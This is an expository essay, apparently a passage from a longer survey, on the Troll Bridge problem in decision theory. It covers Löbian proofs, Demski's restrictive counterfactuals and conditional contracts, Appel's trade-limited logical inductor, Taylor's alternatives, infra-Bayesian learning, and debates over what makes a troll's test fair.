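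The agent then has no such proof to ignore. PA can prove from the agent's code that the agent crosses for the payoff, and therefore that U = 10. If PA also proved cross → U = −10, it would be inconsistent. So the conditional and counterfactual expectations of crossing are both 10. They differ only in a hypothetical that never comes true, so the bookie has no difference to exploit.

Something similar happens if the troll tests whether PA is consistent. PA proves that this agent crosses, so "cross → U = −10" is equivalent to □⊥. To use Löb's theorem, PA would have to prove □□⊥ → □⊥. It can't, because it would then prove □⊥, which is false, and PA is sound. An agent that gives □⊥ a probability of one in a thousand has a conditional expectation of 9.98 for crossing, and its counterfactual expectation should be the same. The agent with the logical graph also expected 9.98, but it needed someone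 to draw the graph.

Demski presents this agent only as a proof of concept, because its expectations agree by luck. Restrictive CDT needs rules that make the expectations converge as the agent learns, without letting a proof of cross → U = −10 settle what would happen if the agent crossed. One reader thought it unreasonable for an agent to hold an unrevisable belief that crossing yields 10, and Demski agreed that experience must be able to change the belief. He hasn't proved that the two expectations will converge, but he expects a lasting disagreement between them to give a patient agent a reason to test the action. He thinks an agent that isn't worried about irreversible harm will keep testing, and that this will bring the expectations together.

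### A troll that targets the new agent

The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations differ. Demski thinks this would make the problem pointless. The troll would punish anyone who didn't choose as EDT does. Since EDT doesn't cross, nobody could cross safely, and there would be nothing wrong with staying.

The reader who had objected to unrevisable beliefs suggested a harder variant, in which the agent gets its counterfactuals from some system X and the troll blows up the bridge if X is inconsistent. If X is similar enough to PA, the original proof also works inside X, and the agent does not cross. To avoid this, X must lack some rule of inference that PA has. The reader asked why, in that case, the agent should not use a weaker logic from the beginning instead of two separate systems.

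Demski replied that X was meant to be extremely weak, since counterfactuals may have to violate logic, but he still called the objection a serious concern. An agent that started with no logic could come to believe something like PA through learning, and would then be vulnerable. His own proposal might also fail if the traders began with the wrong distribution of money. He said he wanted a definition of rationality broad enough to permit crossing, and wasn't trying to show that staying is irrational.

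This achieves less than it may appear to, but it matters by Demski's own test for a real Troll Bridge problem, because the agent would no longer fail under every prior. The reader wasn't satisfied and doubted that a "right" prior exists. Nobody can identify a wrong inference in the Troll Bridge proof, and lack of data isn't the reason, so a good learner might well learn to accept the proof.

### Bets with a refund

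Demski's most specific suggestion for restrictive CDT is to replace the basic conditional C(A|B) with a conditional contract. A contract on A given B pays out if A and B are both true. The buyer loses the stake if B is true and A is false, and gets it back if B is false.

Refunds would let the logical hypothesis win in the repeated Newcomb problem. A trader again buys the one-box payoff at 5 and sells the two-box payoff at 6. The contract for the action the agent doesn't take is void, and the trader makes 5 on the other. The physical traders lose money in every such round.

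Ordinary conditional bets already offer refunds, but they are made of simpler bets. Suppose B has a probability of 0.5 and "A and B" has a probability of 0.3. One share in "A and B" costs 0.30, and 0.6 of a share in "not B" also costs 0.30. Together they cost 0.60 and pay 1 if A and B are both true, 0.60 if B is false, and nothing otherwise. The price is the conditional probability given by the ratio formula:

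P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The Troll Bridge problem recurs with this formula. Let B be "the agent crosses" and A be "the bridge blows up". If PA proves that B implies A, a share in "A and B" must cost the same as a share in B, so the ratio of their prices is 1. Any trader can enforce this by buying and selling the two shares separately.

Demski would therefore sell the contract as a unit whose parts can't be traded separately. Suppose a contract on an explosion given crossing costs 0.01 although PA has proved that crossing causes an explosion. A trader who trusts the proof can buy the contract, but makes money only if the agent crosses and the bridge blows up. If the agent stays, the trader gets the stake back. So the trader can't push the price up to 1 unless explosions really happen. Demski admitted that this "sounds like a huge hack".

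This view also departs from the usual theory of probability. Philosophers such as Alan Hájek have argued that conditional probability is a basic notion, partly because the ratio formula gives no answer when B has probability 0. But as far as Demski knows, they still accept the formula whenever it gives an answer, while he would reject it even when B has a positive probability.

The agent also needs the chicken rule again, because if it never takes an action, the market refunds every contract on that action and the prices mean very little. Demski thinks the rule is harmless at the bridge. An agent that crosses does so either because of the chicken rule or because its contracts gave crossing a higher expected value. A proof that crossing is bad doesn't rule out the second reason, so the Löbian proof still fails.

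Another reader asked whether C(A|B) should be a sentence at all, or just a number that measures how strongly the agent would expect A if B were the case. Demski had hoped that the two would amount to the same thing, so that the probability of the sentence equalled the number. A similar hope for ordinary conditionals, known as Stalnaker's thesis, fails. Write B ⇒ A for a conditional whose probability always equals P(A|B), even after the agent learns whether A is true. Splitting into the cases where A is true and where it is false gives

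P(A|B) = P(B ⇒ A | A) P(A) + P(B ⇒ A | not A) P(not A) = 1 × P(A) + 0 × P(not A) = P(A)

so learning B would never change the probability of anything. Demski conceded that his hope for counterfactuals might be mistaken in the same way.

In 2021, Demski believed the problem of counterfactuals was "mostly settled" apart from the mathematics, but he gave no full construction. He and his colleagues had not worked out a suitable conditional contract for logical inductors. Readers later asked about progress, and one offered a theory under which the agent was supposed to cross the bridge and avoid the Dutch book. That reader hadn't fully formalised the theory and had no account of how the agent would learn. People were still linking to Demski's post in January 2026, but nobody seems to have published the missing construction.

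### Taylor's two alternatives

In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor proposed doing without logical counterfactuals. Taylor imagines a robot that learns its source code is A and then takes action X, although it felt it could have taken Y.

Counterfactual nonrealism, one of Taylor's alternatives, is the view that there is no fact about what would have happened. Before the robot acts, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can consider what follows from each action. Afterwards it knows, and every implication about an action it didn't take becomes trivially true. This makes it hard to criticise another agent's choice, because an observer who can predict the choice no longer has useful implications about the alternatives.

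Demski thought that nonrealism had much in common with the subjective theory, but that Taylor had combined it with the inferential theory, which treats an action as just another piece of information. He pointed out that an agent that relies on ordinary implications fails at the bridge, while an agent with basic counterfactuals can reject the reasoning step that stops it from crossing. Taylor agreed that Troll Bridge is a problem for agents with a chicken rule, and that nonrealism probably needs such a rule.

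Taylor's other alternative is policy-dependent source code. If the robot had taken Y, its code would have been something other than A, such as B, and it would have seen B when it looked. This supposition isn't contradictory, but it requires a different past, in which the programmers wrote B. Spurious proofs are then no longer a problem, because a proof that A never takes the ten-dollar bill doesn't establish what a robot with different code would get for taking it. The agent therefore doesn't need a chicken rule.

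Whether this gets an agent across the bridge depends on which other code one imagines it having. If one imagines a program that crosses after sensibly weighing the risks, the bridge holds. But the smallest change to a program that doesn't cross is to add an exception that makes it cross in this one case. A reader recommended such minimal changes, and Taylor accepted them as one form of the idea, but acknowledged that inserting special cases is a "stupid" way to evaluate the counterfactual, one that a troll could punish.

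In another objection, Demski imagined an agent that repeatedly chooses between going left, which always yields 10, and going right, which yields 5. To evaluate going right, the agent must imagine that its programmers gave it different code, and worlds with such odd programmers may differ from ours in other ways. If going right yields 100 in some of them, the agent may go right despite its long record of better results from going left. Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine a program built to maximise its payoff going right with its code unchanged, and compared the difficulty to the Smoking Lesion. Taylor later concluded that policy-dependent source code works less well than it had seemed, and has since explored counterfactuals in linear logic, which restricts how often an argument may use each assumption.

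## The view that the agent should hold its logic less tightly

Every Löbian proof about the bridge depends on the claim that if there were a proof that crossing is bad, the agent would believe it and stay. Restrictive CDT breaks this connection in the agent's counterfactuals, but the agent's beliefs still follow logic strictly. One can instead let the beliefs follow logic less strictly and have the agent keep choosing by conditional expectations.

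### A market with a limit on trades

The most developed proposal of this kind is in *Passing Troll Bridge*, the 2018 post in which Alex Appel (who posts as Diffractor) found the loophole in the budgets of logical inductors. In Appel's version of the problem, the agent gets 1 for crossing, 0.5 for staying, and 0 for crossing while exploring.

Appel closes the loophole by capping the number of shares a trader can trade in a day at its current worst-case wealth. The market scales down any larger order. A trader with a worst-case wealth of 10 that orders 1,000 shares gets only 10, even if the theorem prover has already proved the sentence and the purchase carries no risk.

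Suppose the theorem prover has proved, before round n, that crossing in round n yields 0. An agent using a standard inductor would believe the proof and cross only while exploring, so crossing would yield 0. With Appel's limit, a trader who buys because of the proof soon reaches its maximum, and a richer trader on the other side can hold the price down. The agent may then still expect more from crossing, cross deliberately and get 1. The assumed proof no longer makes its own conclusion true, so the Löbian argument can't start. The agent would disbelieve a proof that a deliberate crossing ends in an explosion, but if it crosses safely, a sound theorem prover never produces such a proof.

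### Keeping one trader rich

The argument needs a trader who stays rich enough to keep the agent crossing. Appel adds this trader, the enforcer, to the market and treats all the other traders as a single opponent, the supertrader.

The enforcer waits until the market's estimate for staying has settled within 0.005 of 0.5. It then buys shares that pay out if crossing goes well, but only when they cost less than 0.51, and it spends everything it has if the price falls to 0.505. The bets are conditional on crossing, so the enforcer loses nothing if the agent stays. As long as its money lasts, the expected value of crossing remains above 0.505 and the expected value of staying remains below it, so the agent crosses in every round when it isn't exploring.

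Only the supertrader can sell the enforcer its shares, so it can force the price down only if it can trade more shares than the enforcer. Appel derives an upper bound on the supertrader's trades that starts at 7 shares and shrinks as the enforcer wins. The designer can make the enforcer's starting budget as large as they like.

The supertrader also loses money. It sells shares for at most 0.51 each, and each share pays 1 whenever the agent crosses deliberately. Suppose the agent explores in one round out of ten and crosses in half of those. In twenty rounds, the supertrader loses at least 0.49 per share in the eighteen when the agent crosses deliberately, wins at most 0.51 in the one when it explores by crossing, and breaks even in the one when it explores by staying. It loses about 0.42 per share on average.

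Appel didn't prove the last step, which is that a gambler who keeps betting at bad odds against a much richer opponent will very probably never catch up. He cites the classical results on "gambler's ruin" and is "extremely confident" that a suitable version exists. That seems reasonable, because a standard result called Ville's inequality implies that a gambler who starts with 7, never gets better than fair odds and can't go into debt has at most a 7 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000. But someone would still have to adapt this to a market in which the exploration is only pseudorandom and the payoffs may become known late.

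The enforcer could run out of money if the theorem prover proved every explosion immediately but took much longer to prove most safe crossings. The enforcer would then pay for its losses long before it collected its winnings. Appel therefore assumes that the order of proofs isn't biased against crossing. This assumption holds if the agent observes its payoff after each round.

The altered market is not a logical inductor. A trader that could place rapidly growing bets on proved sentences would exploit it, because prices approach 1 too slowly after a proof. Appel claims that every theorem in *Logical Induction* still holds, because the traders in those proofs either make small enough bets already or can be changed to do so. If so, prices must still approach 1 along any easily listed sequence of provable sentences. The limit would then only delay belief in those sentences, but the delay is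 enough to block an argument that works only if the agent believes a proof about round n by round n.

The post calls the construction "horribly hacky" and predicts that the true solution will drop exploration. The agent crosses only because its designer already knew that crossing was good and gave a fortune to a trader who would insist on it. Still, if the unproved step holds, some starting beliefs do lead the agent to cross, which was Demski's condition for escaping a real Troll Bridge problem.

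### Whether there is a reason to be loose

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski calls this approach "worryingly unprincipled" and compares it to telling someone that it is generally better not to be exploitable, "but hang loose in this one case, would you?" Traders can exploit a market that prices a proved sentence below 1, as in the Dutch book against doubting a logical truth. The usual standards for beliefs favour raising the price to 1, and no standard for beliefs favours keeping it lower. But an agent that raises it may stop crossing the bridge.

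The limit on trades that protects the agent from a Löbian proof also delays its response to ordinary proofs. In the five-and-ten problem, Appel imagines a rich trader who bets that anyone who takes the ten will be mauled by wolves. In a standard inductor, a proof that the ten pays 10 and involves no wolves lets a small trader outbid the rich one, so the agent takes the ten. With a limit on trades, the small trader can't outbid the rich one, and the agent may go on taking the five until exploration has bankrupted the rich trader.

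But quick belief has its own dangers. Appel suspects that the loophole in standard inductors lets spurious proofs back in, and that one could make any inductor settle on either bill by choosing the order of proofs. Appel doesn't claim to have proved this, but it is some reason, independent of the troll, for an agent to hold its logic less tightly.

A different answer is to question the standard behind Demski's objection. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who works on the theory of learning agents, asked in the comments why an agent should care about being exploitable by traders if nobody in its environment can make those trades. In her view, beliefs serve action, so the requirements on beliefs should come from what helps an agent act well. Kosoy was discussing logical induction in general, but if she is right, exploitability by hypothetical traders is a weak reason to make an agent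 hold its logic more tightly when it acts better holding it loosely. Demski accepted this as a weakness of arguments from exploitation, but he still trusted them because they have often led to properties that seem appealing for other reasons. He said he would welcome a formal link to practical success.

He also did not rule out a better justification for holding logic less tightly, and suggested that one could see his conditional contracts as an attempt to provide it.

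### Stopping before the bad proof

A person at the bridge might cross by not thinking too hard. One reader of *Troll Bridge* described deciding that they would probably be fine, because they are generally reasonable and the troll punishes only bad reasons, and then giving the matter no more thought. The reader proposed giving an agent a special action, "stop thinking about this", and having the agent regularly use EDT to consider whether to take it.

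Demski first asked what would make the agent stop reasoning. More thought usually helps, so an agent will normally want to continue. If it stops because it has seen where the Troll Bridge proof leads, it has already reasoned too far. He thought the proposal assumed a solution to another hard problem, that of reasoning only as far as it helps. He also did not consider the result EDT, since ordinary EDT has to finish calculating its expectations before it compares actions.

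It is also hard for the agent to stop thinking at the right time. The Löbian proof is short, so the agent may find it before it considers stopping. To be safe, it would have to stop very early, when its beliefs are still poor and it can't judge well which thoughts are harmful. If it wrongly avoids a useful line of thought, it has no way to discover the mistake. In Demski's policy-selection sketch, relying on earlier prices also only delayed the refusal to cross.

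The reader then suggested letting the agent undo its thoughts. If it found the Troll Bridge proof, it would restore its beliefs from before the search, forbid that line of reasoning, and search elsewhere. It couldn't roll back every thought that lowered its expected utility, because it would then ignore all bad news. The reader proposed that the agent choose its own rule for when to roll back. An agent using EDT would reject "forget everything unpleasant", since following that rule would lead it to delude itself and do badly, but it might approve "roll back after any Troll Bridge proof".

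Demski pointed out that an exact rollback achieves nothing, because the agent would have the same thoughts again. Something in the restored state has to be different, and the agent may be able to work out what it forgot from the unusual path its search now takes. Requiring the decision to roll back to use only what the agent knew beforehand is the same as stopping early.

Demski gave an example in which even perfect forgetting fails. A powerful being called Omega rewards one action and punishes every other, but only if the agent realises that Omega is doing this. An agent that realises it and then rolls back has already triggered the scheme but no longer knows which action earns the reward, so Omega will probably punish it. Demski called rolled-back states "contaminated" and the approach "phony updatelessness", since the agent pretends not to have learned something while keeping some of the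 benefits of having learned it.

These replies don't fully answer one of the reader's arguments. If the agent habitually avoids such proofs, its crossing doesn't show that the chicken rule made it cross. It may have crossed because it sensibly avoided the reasoning that would have stopped it. This argument challenges the same step as the limit on trades does, because in both cases the agent can cross for an acceptable reason even if a proof against crossing exists. But the reader didn't specify the agent precisely enough to check the argument, and conceded that a more complicated Löbian proof might work.

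The reader later turned the complaint on Demski, because an agent with his counterfactuals might cross even after proving that crossing yields −10, and so seemed to ignore conclusive evidence. Demski agreed that this was "precisely the sacrifice" he was making, but said that stopping and rolling back required the same sacrifice. Any agent whose expectations about its actions follow everything it can prove will not cross. He preferred to make the sacrifice in the counterfactuals, where a record of safe crossings could justify it, because he doesn't regard a proof as evidence about what would happen in a case that never arises.

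### Learning without logic

Perhaps an agent doesn't need to respect logic at all. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Appel, is a theory of learning for agents that can't fully describe their world. An ordinary Bayesian agent is guaranteed to succeed only if its prior includes something close to the truth, but no agent can contain a complete model of a predictor that is simulating it. In Filan's 2022 interview, *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains that an infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. The agent maximizes its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set. If the real environment is in the set, the agent can expect at least that much utility.

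The interview illustrates this with an agent that sees one bit, 0 or 1, each day. The bits on even days follow a pattern, and the agent knows nothing about the others. A Bayesian who treats the odd days as fair coin flips will be wrong if two thirds of those bits are 0. Kosoy points out that this error can also stop the agent from learning the pattern on the even days. An infra-Bayesian can use a hypothesis that states the pattern and allows any bits on the odd days.

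Whether an agent that plans for the worst case crosses the bridge depends on its set of distributions. If every distribution in the set gives an explosion a probability between 0 and 0.3, the worst expected payoff for crossing is 10 − 20 × 0.3, or 4, and the agent crosses. If the set includes probabilities up to 0.6, the worst expected payoff is −2, and the agent stays. An agent that starts with the wider set will therefore cross only if it can learn to narrow it.

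Demski said in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that infra-Bayesianism doesn't respect logic in the way a meaningful solution to Troll Bridge requires. Kosoy asked for a toy problem in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail for this reason. Demski had none and didn't claim one existed. He said it isn't clear how to pose a real Troll Bridge problem for such an agent. The obvious translation has a troll that punishes exploration, and he had already set that case aside for simple reinforcement learners. An infra-Bayesian agent also doesn't need forced exploration, since it can experiment when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting.

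Kosoy thought it "rather clear" that such agents can learn if the environment has no traps, which are mistakes the agent can't recover from. Her simple case was a finite set of hypotheses about a world divided into episodes, with nothing carried over from one to the next. A repeated bridge with a payoff of −10 for each explosion could fit this description, but a bridge that kills the agent would be a trap.

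Demski found it "quite plausible" that infra-Bayesian agents and other learners handle Troll Bridge well, because they eventually discard any hypothesis that keeps them off the bridge. He doubted that this would explain why crossing is right. He expected a highly capable learner to reason logically somewhere inside, even if its learning algorithm contains no logic, so one could still ask how that reasoning avoids the Löbian proof. He wouldn't claim that AI alignment probably needs the answer, but he thought it important for understanding counterfactuals.

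The distinction is fair, though drawing it concedes a lot. If a learner reliably crosses, a designer who only wants the 10 has what they need. But a guarantee about the learning algorithm covers only its long-run results, so it doesn't rule out a Löbian proof inside the learner causing a failure along the way.

Kosoy's framework does allow for reasoning about mathematics. In what she calls Turing reinforcement learning, the agent also has a computer on which it can run programs, so it can be uncertain about the output of a computation much as it is uncertain about the world. She suggested studying Troll Bridge with an infra-Bayesian version of modal logic, the logic of operators such as □, but didn't know what the result would be.

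Nobody seems to have published that analysis, although work on infra-Bayesian agents continues. Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, start from the observation that classical reinforcement learning assumes that the environment's behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's policy. A troll that inspects an agent's reasons for crossing violates this assumption.

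## Where the views part: fair tests and the authority of proof

Most people who disagree about Troll Bridge accept the same theorem. They disagree about whether a good agent should pass the troll's test, and whether an agent that has proved an action is bad must also expect it to be bad.

### Fallenstein's "evil" problems

Every agent does badly in some decision problem. Fallenstein described a world that contains a copy of a chosen agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. She called this the agent's "evil" decision problem. Suppose the actions are left and right, and a visitor gets 0 for doing the same as the copy and 10 for doing the opposite. If the chosen agent goes left, so does its copy, and the agent gets 0, while a trivial program that always goes right gets 10.

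Another program in the agent's place could have done better if the copy were left unchanged. Fallenstein calls this a physical counterfactual. In a logical counterfactual, the agent's own program would have returned "right". The copy would then have gone right too, and the payoff would still have been 0. This agrees with PA's proof that either action yields 0.

The optimality theorem for proof-based agents compares an agent with its possible replacements. An agent with a strong enough theory gets the 10 in a weaker agent's evil problem, because it is a different program from the copy, but it has an evil problem of its own.

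Troll Bridge looks much the same if one trusts PA's implications. A program that crossed without thinking would have got 10, but PA proves that this agent would have got −10 by crossing. The two problems differ only for someone who accepts the disputed counterfactual, that the bridge would have held if this agent's own program had returned "cross". Theories of counterfactuals disagree about what the agent could have done, so "the agent could have done better" can't be neutral evidence against one of them.

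### What makes a troll fair

Under one proposed standard, which avoids counterfactuals, a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on the agent's choice and on predictions of that choice. A contributor to the same forums defended this standard because a single algorithm can do as well as possible on every problem in a broad class of fair problems. In other problems, an agent may do worse because it is clever, for example if the other players gang up on anyone who is too good at the game. Someone else objected that the standard excludes problems that look solvable, such as a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent does worse because it can work out what a weaker predictor has predicted.

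The troll that tests PA's consistency meets this standard, since any two agents that cross get the same payoff. Demski's troll for the agent with the distribution P does not, because it checks whether P(cross) = 0. This is awkward for Demski, who thinks this agent's refusal to cross is the more serious failure.

But the simpler troll can stop this agent too. Suppose P gives 0 to exactly the sentences that PA refutes, and PA can prove this about P. Now reason within PA:

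1. Suppose that PA proves cross → U = −10, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent didn't cross for the payoff, so P(cross) = 0, which means that PA refutes crossing.
3. PA can verify that it refutes crossing, and that this makes the agent cross. So PA also proves that the agent crosses.
4. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves cross → U = −10. So the agent does not cross the bridge, even if the troll ignores the agent's reasoning.

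Demski uses a different standard, which requires that the agent fail whatever its prior and that there still seem to be a way to cross safely. In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, he adds that supporters of the theory under test should agree that the "dumb reason" is a bad one, so he chooses the reason to suit the theory. For someone who thinks agents should evaluate actions by proof, he picks an inconsistency in PA, because in most situations a proof-based agent would expect little from its own future decisions if PA were inconsistent.

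He also tried a general definition, in which a reason is dumb if the agent's own way of evaluating consequences implies that its actions will turn out badly. He found this definition ambiguous in cases such as the chicken rule and preferred to ask the theory's supporters.

That seems to give supporters a veto, and some of them use it by insisting that the agent controls whether PA is consistent. But someone who says that an inconsistent logic is no cause for concern at the bridge should be ready to say the same elsewhere.

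Demski's three requirements sort the problems as follows:

| What brings the bad payoff | Does the agent fail whatever its prior? | Does there seem to be a way out? | Do the agent's supporters think the reason is bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing when PA is inconsistent | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Crossing while exploring (simple learner) | No | Yes | Perhaps |
| Crossing without a record of safe crossings | Yes | No | No |
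| Doing the same as one's own copy | Yes | No | No |

An unrealistic troll can still be a fair test. Demski says practical cases might involve alien superintelligences trolling a human-made AI, which isn't high on his list of concerns. He uses the example because it is hard to work out what a theory of counterfactuals implies in a complicated real situation.

Demski also allows that Troll Bridge may be too hard, in which case we have to accept that agents are vulnerable to it. He finds this more plausible than the view that the agent's expectation is perfectly reasonable. A general theorem could settle the matter by showing that, for every agent that can reason about itself, some troll meets Demski's requirements and still keeps the agent off the bridge. Failing at the bridge would then be no more of a fault than failing one's own evil problem. A single agent that has sensible beliefs and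 gets past every such troll would show the opposite. Nobody has proved such a theorem or produced such an agent.

### Chantiel's general troll

The longest argument about fairness began with chantiel, the commenter who had suggested that an agent could cross by not thinking too hard. Chantiel doubted that any definition of a dumb reason would apply to EDT but not to its rivals. Under one candidate definition, an agent crosses for a dumb reason if it follows the chicken rule, or if it expects a good result when crossing provably has a bad one.

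Chantiel then considered an agent with any counterfactuals at all, provided that it expects more than −10 from staying:

1. Suppose that PA proves cross → U = −10, and that the agent crosses.
2. Either the chicken rule made it cross, or it expected more than −10 from crossing.
3. The chicken rule is a dumb reason, so in that case the bridge blows up.
4. If the agent expected more than −10, it expected a good result from an action that provably has a bad one. This is also a dumb reason, so the bridge blows up.
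5. So if PA proves cross → U = −10, then cross → U = −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it.

The only escape chantiel could see was to expect −10 or less from staying, which would be silly.

Demski admitted that this definition briefly confused him, but replied that it begs the question of how to evaluate actions. A troll that punishes people for crossing against a proof will obviously punish anyone whose counterfactuals don't follow proofs. The only surprise is that the troll also punishes agents whose counterfactuals do follow proofs, such as EDT agents.

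The objection is even stronger than Demski made it. In his shorter wording, the troll blows up the bridge if someone crosses when there is a proof that crossing is bad. The argument then doesn't need the agent's code. If PA proves cross → U = −10 and anyone crosses, the troll's rule gives them −10. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that crossing yields −10. Since PA is sound, the bridge blows up under everyone who crosses, including a program that crosses without thinking. No theory should recommend crossing such a bridge, so the problem can't be used to distinguish good theories from bad ones. Under Chantiel's own wording, the unthinking program crosses safely, but the bridge still blows up under every agent that crosses for the payoff.

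### A missing provability sign

Chantiel next argued from Demski's own criterion. Demski wants counterfactuals to line up with reality, which means that an agent that takes an action should get what it expected. A supporter of his theory should therefore agree that it is bad to cross with counterfactuals that don't line up. In Chantiel's version, the troll punishes this. Chantiel again supposed that PA proves cross → U = −10 and that the agent crosses, and claimed that the agent must have crossed either because of the chicken rule or because its counterfactuals didn't line up with reality. Both are bad reasons, so the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves cross → U = −10 without the initial supposition.

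Demski accepted that being out of line with reality was a fair choice of dumb reason, but he didn't think the result would embarrass him much. If the proof worked, he would keep his theory and never cross such bridges, because he would believe that the bridge really does blow up under such an agent. An agent that stayed would be reasoning correctly, and one that crossed would have started from wrong counterfactuals, which he called a case of "garbage in, garbage out". In the usual Troll Bridge problem, by contrast, the agent has a completely correct description of its situation and still seems to mishandle it. Demski also complained that chantiel hadn't proved that the agent stays, but withdrew this because the usual argument has to assume that PA is consistent.

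He then found the mistake. The supposition is that PA proves cross → U = −10, but it doesn't follow that crossing yields −10. To show that the agent's counterfactuals don't match reality, one must first show what the reality is, and that is the conclusion of the argument. Chantiel had in effect dropped the □ from □(cross → U = −10), which PA can't do in general because it doesn't prove □φ → φ for every φ.

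The missing sign also leaves this troll's action undetermined. Suppose the agent expects 10 from crossing, and the troll blows up the bridge exactly when this expectation is false. Both outcomes fit this rule. If the bridge holds, the agent gets 10, so its expectation is true and the troll has no reason to act. If the bridge blows up, the expectation is false, so the rule requires the explosion. In the same way, Löb's theorem shows that a sentence asserting its own provability is true, but nothing settles whether a sentence asserting its own truth is true or false.

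### Whether a proof is evidence about an action

Chantiel accepted the correction but still worried that Demski's agent would ignore conclusive evidence. If PA proves cross → U = −10 and the agent crosses without the chicken rule, its own proof system shows that its counterfactual is wrong. Chantiel questioned why anyone should then trust the agent's other counterfactuals.

Demski accepted this as the sacrifice that crossing requires, but he rejected the description. He used "lining up with reality" to mean that when the agent takes an action, it sees the result it predicted. He argued that a counterfactual that conflicts with a proof is logically wrong, and that calling it wrong in reality assumes that counterfactual situations are real and obey logical implication. To posit a troll that punishes the agent for departing from the proof is again to insist that the right answer is to stay.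 He added that an agent that works as he describes never encounters the proof, and that its counterfactuals never conflict with logic, although they could.

The five-and-ten problem, which Demski also cites, supports his view that an agent must disregard some proofs about its actions. An agent that has proved that it will take the ten can also prove that taking the five yields a million. If every proof of this form were conclusive evidence about an action, the agent should take the five, even though it is worth less. This argument doesn't depend on the right answer to Troll Bridge.

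But that example is about an action the agent doesn't take, whereas chantiel's agent crosses. If PA has proved cross → U = −10, then crossing does yield −10, because PA is sound, and an agent that crosses expecting 10 is mistaken. Demski's defence therefore depends on the claim that his agent never encounters the proof. That claim holds for his example of an agent that always expects 10 from crossing, but it remains a hope for an agent that has to learn what to expect.

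Chantiel's worry also applies to ordinary proofs. Suppose an engineer's calculation proves that a footbridge will collapse under the agent's weight, and the agent has never used the bridge. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses, so the agent should heed it, but nothing in Demski's market of conditional contracts forces it to. A defender could plausibly reply that traders who rely on engineering calculations will have made money on other bridges and so will set the price on this one. But those traders may also trust the Löbian proof. The market would have to learn which proofs to trust, and nobody has shown that it would.

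### Trolls that test the rules for counterfactuals

In one variant, the troll tests the consistency of X, the system that supplies the agent's counterfactuals. This variant is harder to dismiss than chantiel's, because anyone who relies on X should agree that an inconsistency in X is a bad reason to cross. The reader who proposed it argued that keeping X separate from PA does not protect the agent, because X still determines what the agent does and may be able to reason about that.

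What would X have to give up? Demski suspects the step from "A and B can't both be true" to "A would be false if B were the case". The reader thought that this only restated his proposal. Applying the argument to a particular X gives a more exact answer. Let X be PA with Demski's basic conditional C(A|B) and its single axiom, that C(A|B) and B together imply A. Suppose the agent crosses only if X proves C(U = 10 | cross). Eisenstat's argument still works for this agent:

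1. Suppose that the agent crosses. Then X proves C(U = 10 | cross).
2. X can verify that it has this proof, and that the proof makes the agent cross. So X proves that the agent crosses.
3. By the axiom, X proves U = 10, and so it proves that X is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, X is inconsistent, and the bridge blows up.

If X is consistent, it therefore can't prove C(U = 10 | cross), and the agent stays. But X has proved only the ordinary implication cross → U = −10. The axiom gives no way to derive C(U = −10 | cross) from this, so the agent doesn't have to expect an explosion. It stays because it has no proof that crossing is good, and Demski never objected to an agent that demands proof staying for that reason.

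An agent that weighs counterfactual expectations doesn't need the proof, so this argument doesn't stop it. The troll could require the agent's expectations to agree with everything X proves, but then it would be punishing departures from proof again.

The troll has different targets in the other proposals. If the troll tests for consistency, an agent with a logical graph faces only the small risk it already accepted. A troll could instead punish agents for having the wrong graph, but nobody has defined the right one. In Appel's market, the obvious target is the enforcer's unearned fortune, but a troll that accepts only earned money would require a record of safe crossings before the first crossing.

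### What a learning guarantee would have to cover

Demski hopes that a theorem about learning will defeat a whole family of Troll Bridge arguments. These arguments work on agents that never learn what happens when they cross, because they refuse to try it. The arguments would fail if one could prove that an agent eventually tests any action on which its counterfactual and conditional expectations keep disagreeing.

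The reader who proposed testing X was sceptical of such theorems because any method of forming subjective beliefs is optimal by the standard of its own prior, so a proof of optimality may not protect an agent that starts with the wrong beliefs about the world. Demski answered that this is a fault of weak theorems. He gave the example of AIXI, an idealised agent whose main guarantee is that it takes the best action as judged by its own prior, which implies little about how much reward it will get. Solomonoff induction, the idealised method of prediction behind AIXI, has a better guarantee, because it never does much worse than any computable predictor. He also pointed to the guarantee that infra-Bayesian agents have when the world fits one of their hypotheses.

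The same reader described an agent with the opposite fixed belief to Demski's agent. It believes that crossing yields −10, so it never crosses. This belief is also correct, because if the agent did cross, it would do so without expecting more from crossing than from staying, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Any guarantee would require an explanation of how an agent moves from the pessimistic belief to the optimistic one.

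Suppose an agent faces the bridge 100 times and thinks there is a 10% chance that crossing always yields 10 and a 90% chance that it always yields −10. A single crossing has an expected value of −8. But if the agent crosses once as an experiment and continues only if it gets 10, it has a 10% chance of getting 1,000 in all and a 90% chance of losing 10, for an expected total of 91. A patient agent will therefore cross in the first round to find out which is true.

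The result depends on whether the troll thinks that crossing to learn is dumb. If it blows up the bridge whenever crossing has the lower expected payoff for that round, the experiment confirms the pessimistic belief, and the agent stays away for the other 99 rounds. If it accepts a worthwhile experiment as a good reason to cross, the bridge holds and the agent learns to cross. By Demski's standard, only the more tolerant troll seems fair, because believers in learning don't think that such experiments are dumb. A critic could complain that this standard lets a theory help choose the tests used to judge it.

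A successful construction would need axioms for counterfactuals, or rules for conditional contracts, that let an agent cross without exposing it to Demski's Dutch book. It would also need a proof that agents with a wide range of priors learn to cross when the troll tolerates experiments, yet still heed the engineer's calculation before stepping onto a weak footbridge. A new troll could defeat the construction by keeping the agent off the bridge whatever the agent's prior. To meet Demski's standard, that troll would have to leave a safe way across and punish something that supporters of learned counterfactuals already consider a mistake.
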